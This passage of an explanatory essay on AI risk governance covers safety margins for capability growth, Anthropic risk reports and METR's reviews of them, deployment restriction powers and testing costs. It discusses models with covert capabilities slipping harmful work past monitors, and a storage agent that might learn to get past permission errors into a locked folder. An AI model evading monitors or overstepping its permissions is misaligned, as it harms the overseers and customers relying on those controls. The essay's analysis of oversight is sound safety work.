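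Under most rules for general AI models, the developer decides after a change whether the model has become more dangerous. With an FDA plan, the company instead agrees beforehand what may change and which result would block the change, so a manager who wants to release an update has less room to reinterpret a bad score.

The approach suits software with one job, whereas the developer of a general model cannot list every ability that another round of training might add. But a company that uses the model for one purpose could still apply it. The storage company could decide now to update its agent only if the new version stays out of the locked folder in all 59 attempts. This checks for one known danger, so the company would still need a safety margin for dangers it doesn't test for.

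### How large a margin to keep

A safety margin means choosing safeguards for a more capable system than the one the tests showed. It should cover what the tests missed and what the system may gain before anyone tests it again:

capability to guard against = measured capability + elicitation gap + growth expected before the next assessment takes effect

The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin is meant to allow for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and the chance that safeguards fail. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

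Some measures of capability grow exponentially, so the allowances for them should be multiplied together. Suppose tests show that an agent can complete jobs that would take a skilled person 4 hours. The company thinks better elicitation could double that figure, and expects it to double every three months as new versions are installed. If the next assessment is six months away, the company should allow for two of those doublings and choose safeguards for jobs of 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 hours. If installing new safeguards takes a month after an assessment, the company should allow for seven months of growth, which gives about 40 hours.

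With monthly assessments and no delay, it would need to allow for only about 10 hours. Testing more often shrinks the allowance for growth but not the allowance for poor elicitation, which could increase if the tests were rushed. Pinning the model's version also shrinks the allowance for growth, as long as the agent's tools and budget stay the same.

The most advanced models may need a very large safety margin. If the length of hacking task they can complete keeps doubling about every 45 days, as in AISI's large-budget tests, it will grow fourfold in three months and sixteenfold in six, the shortest and longest intervals between Anthropic's reports. Anthropic also publishes analyses of individual models between reports, so the real gap between assessments may be shorter.

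A safety margin based on the average growth rate will be too small when progress comes in jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident bound on risk even a few months ahead. A company that accepts this should base its margin on unusually fast growth.

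Anthropic's early experience shows how hard it is to measure a safety margin. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. It had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident ones.

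A developer can instead write down which future models an assessment covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to later models within a specified scope. Anyone using such an assessment can check whether a new model falls outside its scope if that scope depends on things they can measure.

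### A conclusion that depends on limited capability

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. Its first supporting claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without getting caught. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

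A conclusion that a model poses little risk can go out of date if it rests on the model being unable to get harmful work past its monitors. While the model lacks that ability, the risk is low even if the monitors are mediocre and nobody is sure of the model's aims. Once a later model is skilled enough to get past those monitors, the conclusion loses its support, even though nobody has weakened a safeguard. Strong evidence that a model had no wish to do harm would not expire in this way, though new training could still make it out of date.

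Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when a risk first becomes plausible, but calls for the developer to add other evidence, such as monitoring and tests of propensity, as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this other evidence was still weak. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

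The review was fairly light because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The review came out 97 days after the date the report described. By 9 November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the evidence was 117 days old. The conclusion could still have been correct for the new model, but someone would have had to show that its covert abilities were also limited.

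A second METR review shows how long a correction can take. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public therefore learned almost four months later that the warning might have been due in July. Outsiders can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much non-public data and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

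### Who can narrow a deployment

A new assessment helps only if somebody can act on a bad result. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who can widen a deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it. Public documents mention powers to pause, restrict or reroute a system without naming anyone to use them. They also don't name who carries out the risk assessments and writes the quarterly summaries, although the law requires both.

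A company may have assigned these jobs privately. OpenAI did narrow a deployment in August 2026, when it paused internal work on Astra, then unreleased, after finding that the model might meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic's current policy gives its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on deployment plans after each risk report, so they can presumably refuse a plan. But the policy doesn't name anyone who must restrict a model already in use if a test gives a bad result overnight.

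A company could fix this by letting whoever runs the tests restore the previous version's permissions, and requiring a more senior person to widen them again. A mistaken restriction would then waste some hours of work, but the company would mistakenly widen permissions only if two people were wrong.

### What testing and margins cost

Running the tests often costs less than the skilled labor needed for elicitation, which a company cannot buy at short notice. Runs in AISI's large-budget hacking tests cost about $10 on average, so running 350 tasks once each at that rate would cost $3,500.

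The storage agent's review costs show when a test is worth the money. Suppose reviewing an action costs $5 and a harmful action costs $1,000. After an update, the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent can now get past permission errors, which would put the chance of harm at 2% per action; otherwise it is still 0.1%. Skipping review would cost an expected 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $1 = $6.70 per action, so she should review every action, at $5 each, until she knows more.

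If a test shows for certain whether the agent has changed, she will review only if it has, and the expected cost falls to 0.3 × $5 + 0.7 × $1 = $2.20. The test saves $2.80 per action, so a $3,500 test pays for itself after 1,250 actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, delaying the test for a week would waste far more than the test costs. A real test will leave some uncertainty, so it will be worth less, and if the agent acts only twice a day, the savings might never cover the cost of the test.

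Wide safety margins can stop useful work. In August, OpenAI still had its largest planned training run of one kind on hold while it improved its controls. Having too many restrictions can also make them weaker, because staff who keep running into them will ask for exceptions. The drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe begins this way.

Frequent light tests and occasional thorough ones are probably a better use of money than a full assessment of every version. The EU code roughly follows this approach, with lighter tests at set points during development and fuller assessments before release and after major changes. The safety margin can vary with the possible harm. The storage company can accept a narrow margin for its scratch folder, where a wrong guess would lose a few temporary files. It needs a wide margin for customer records, and the cheapest way to get one is probably a nightly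 backup under an account that the agent cannot reach, even with any logins it might find.
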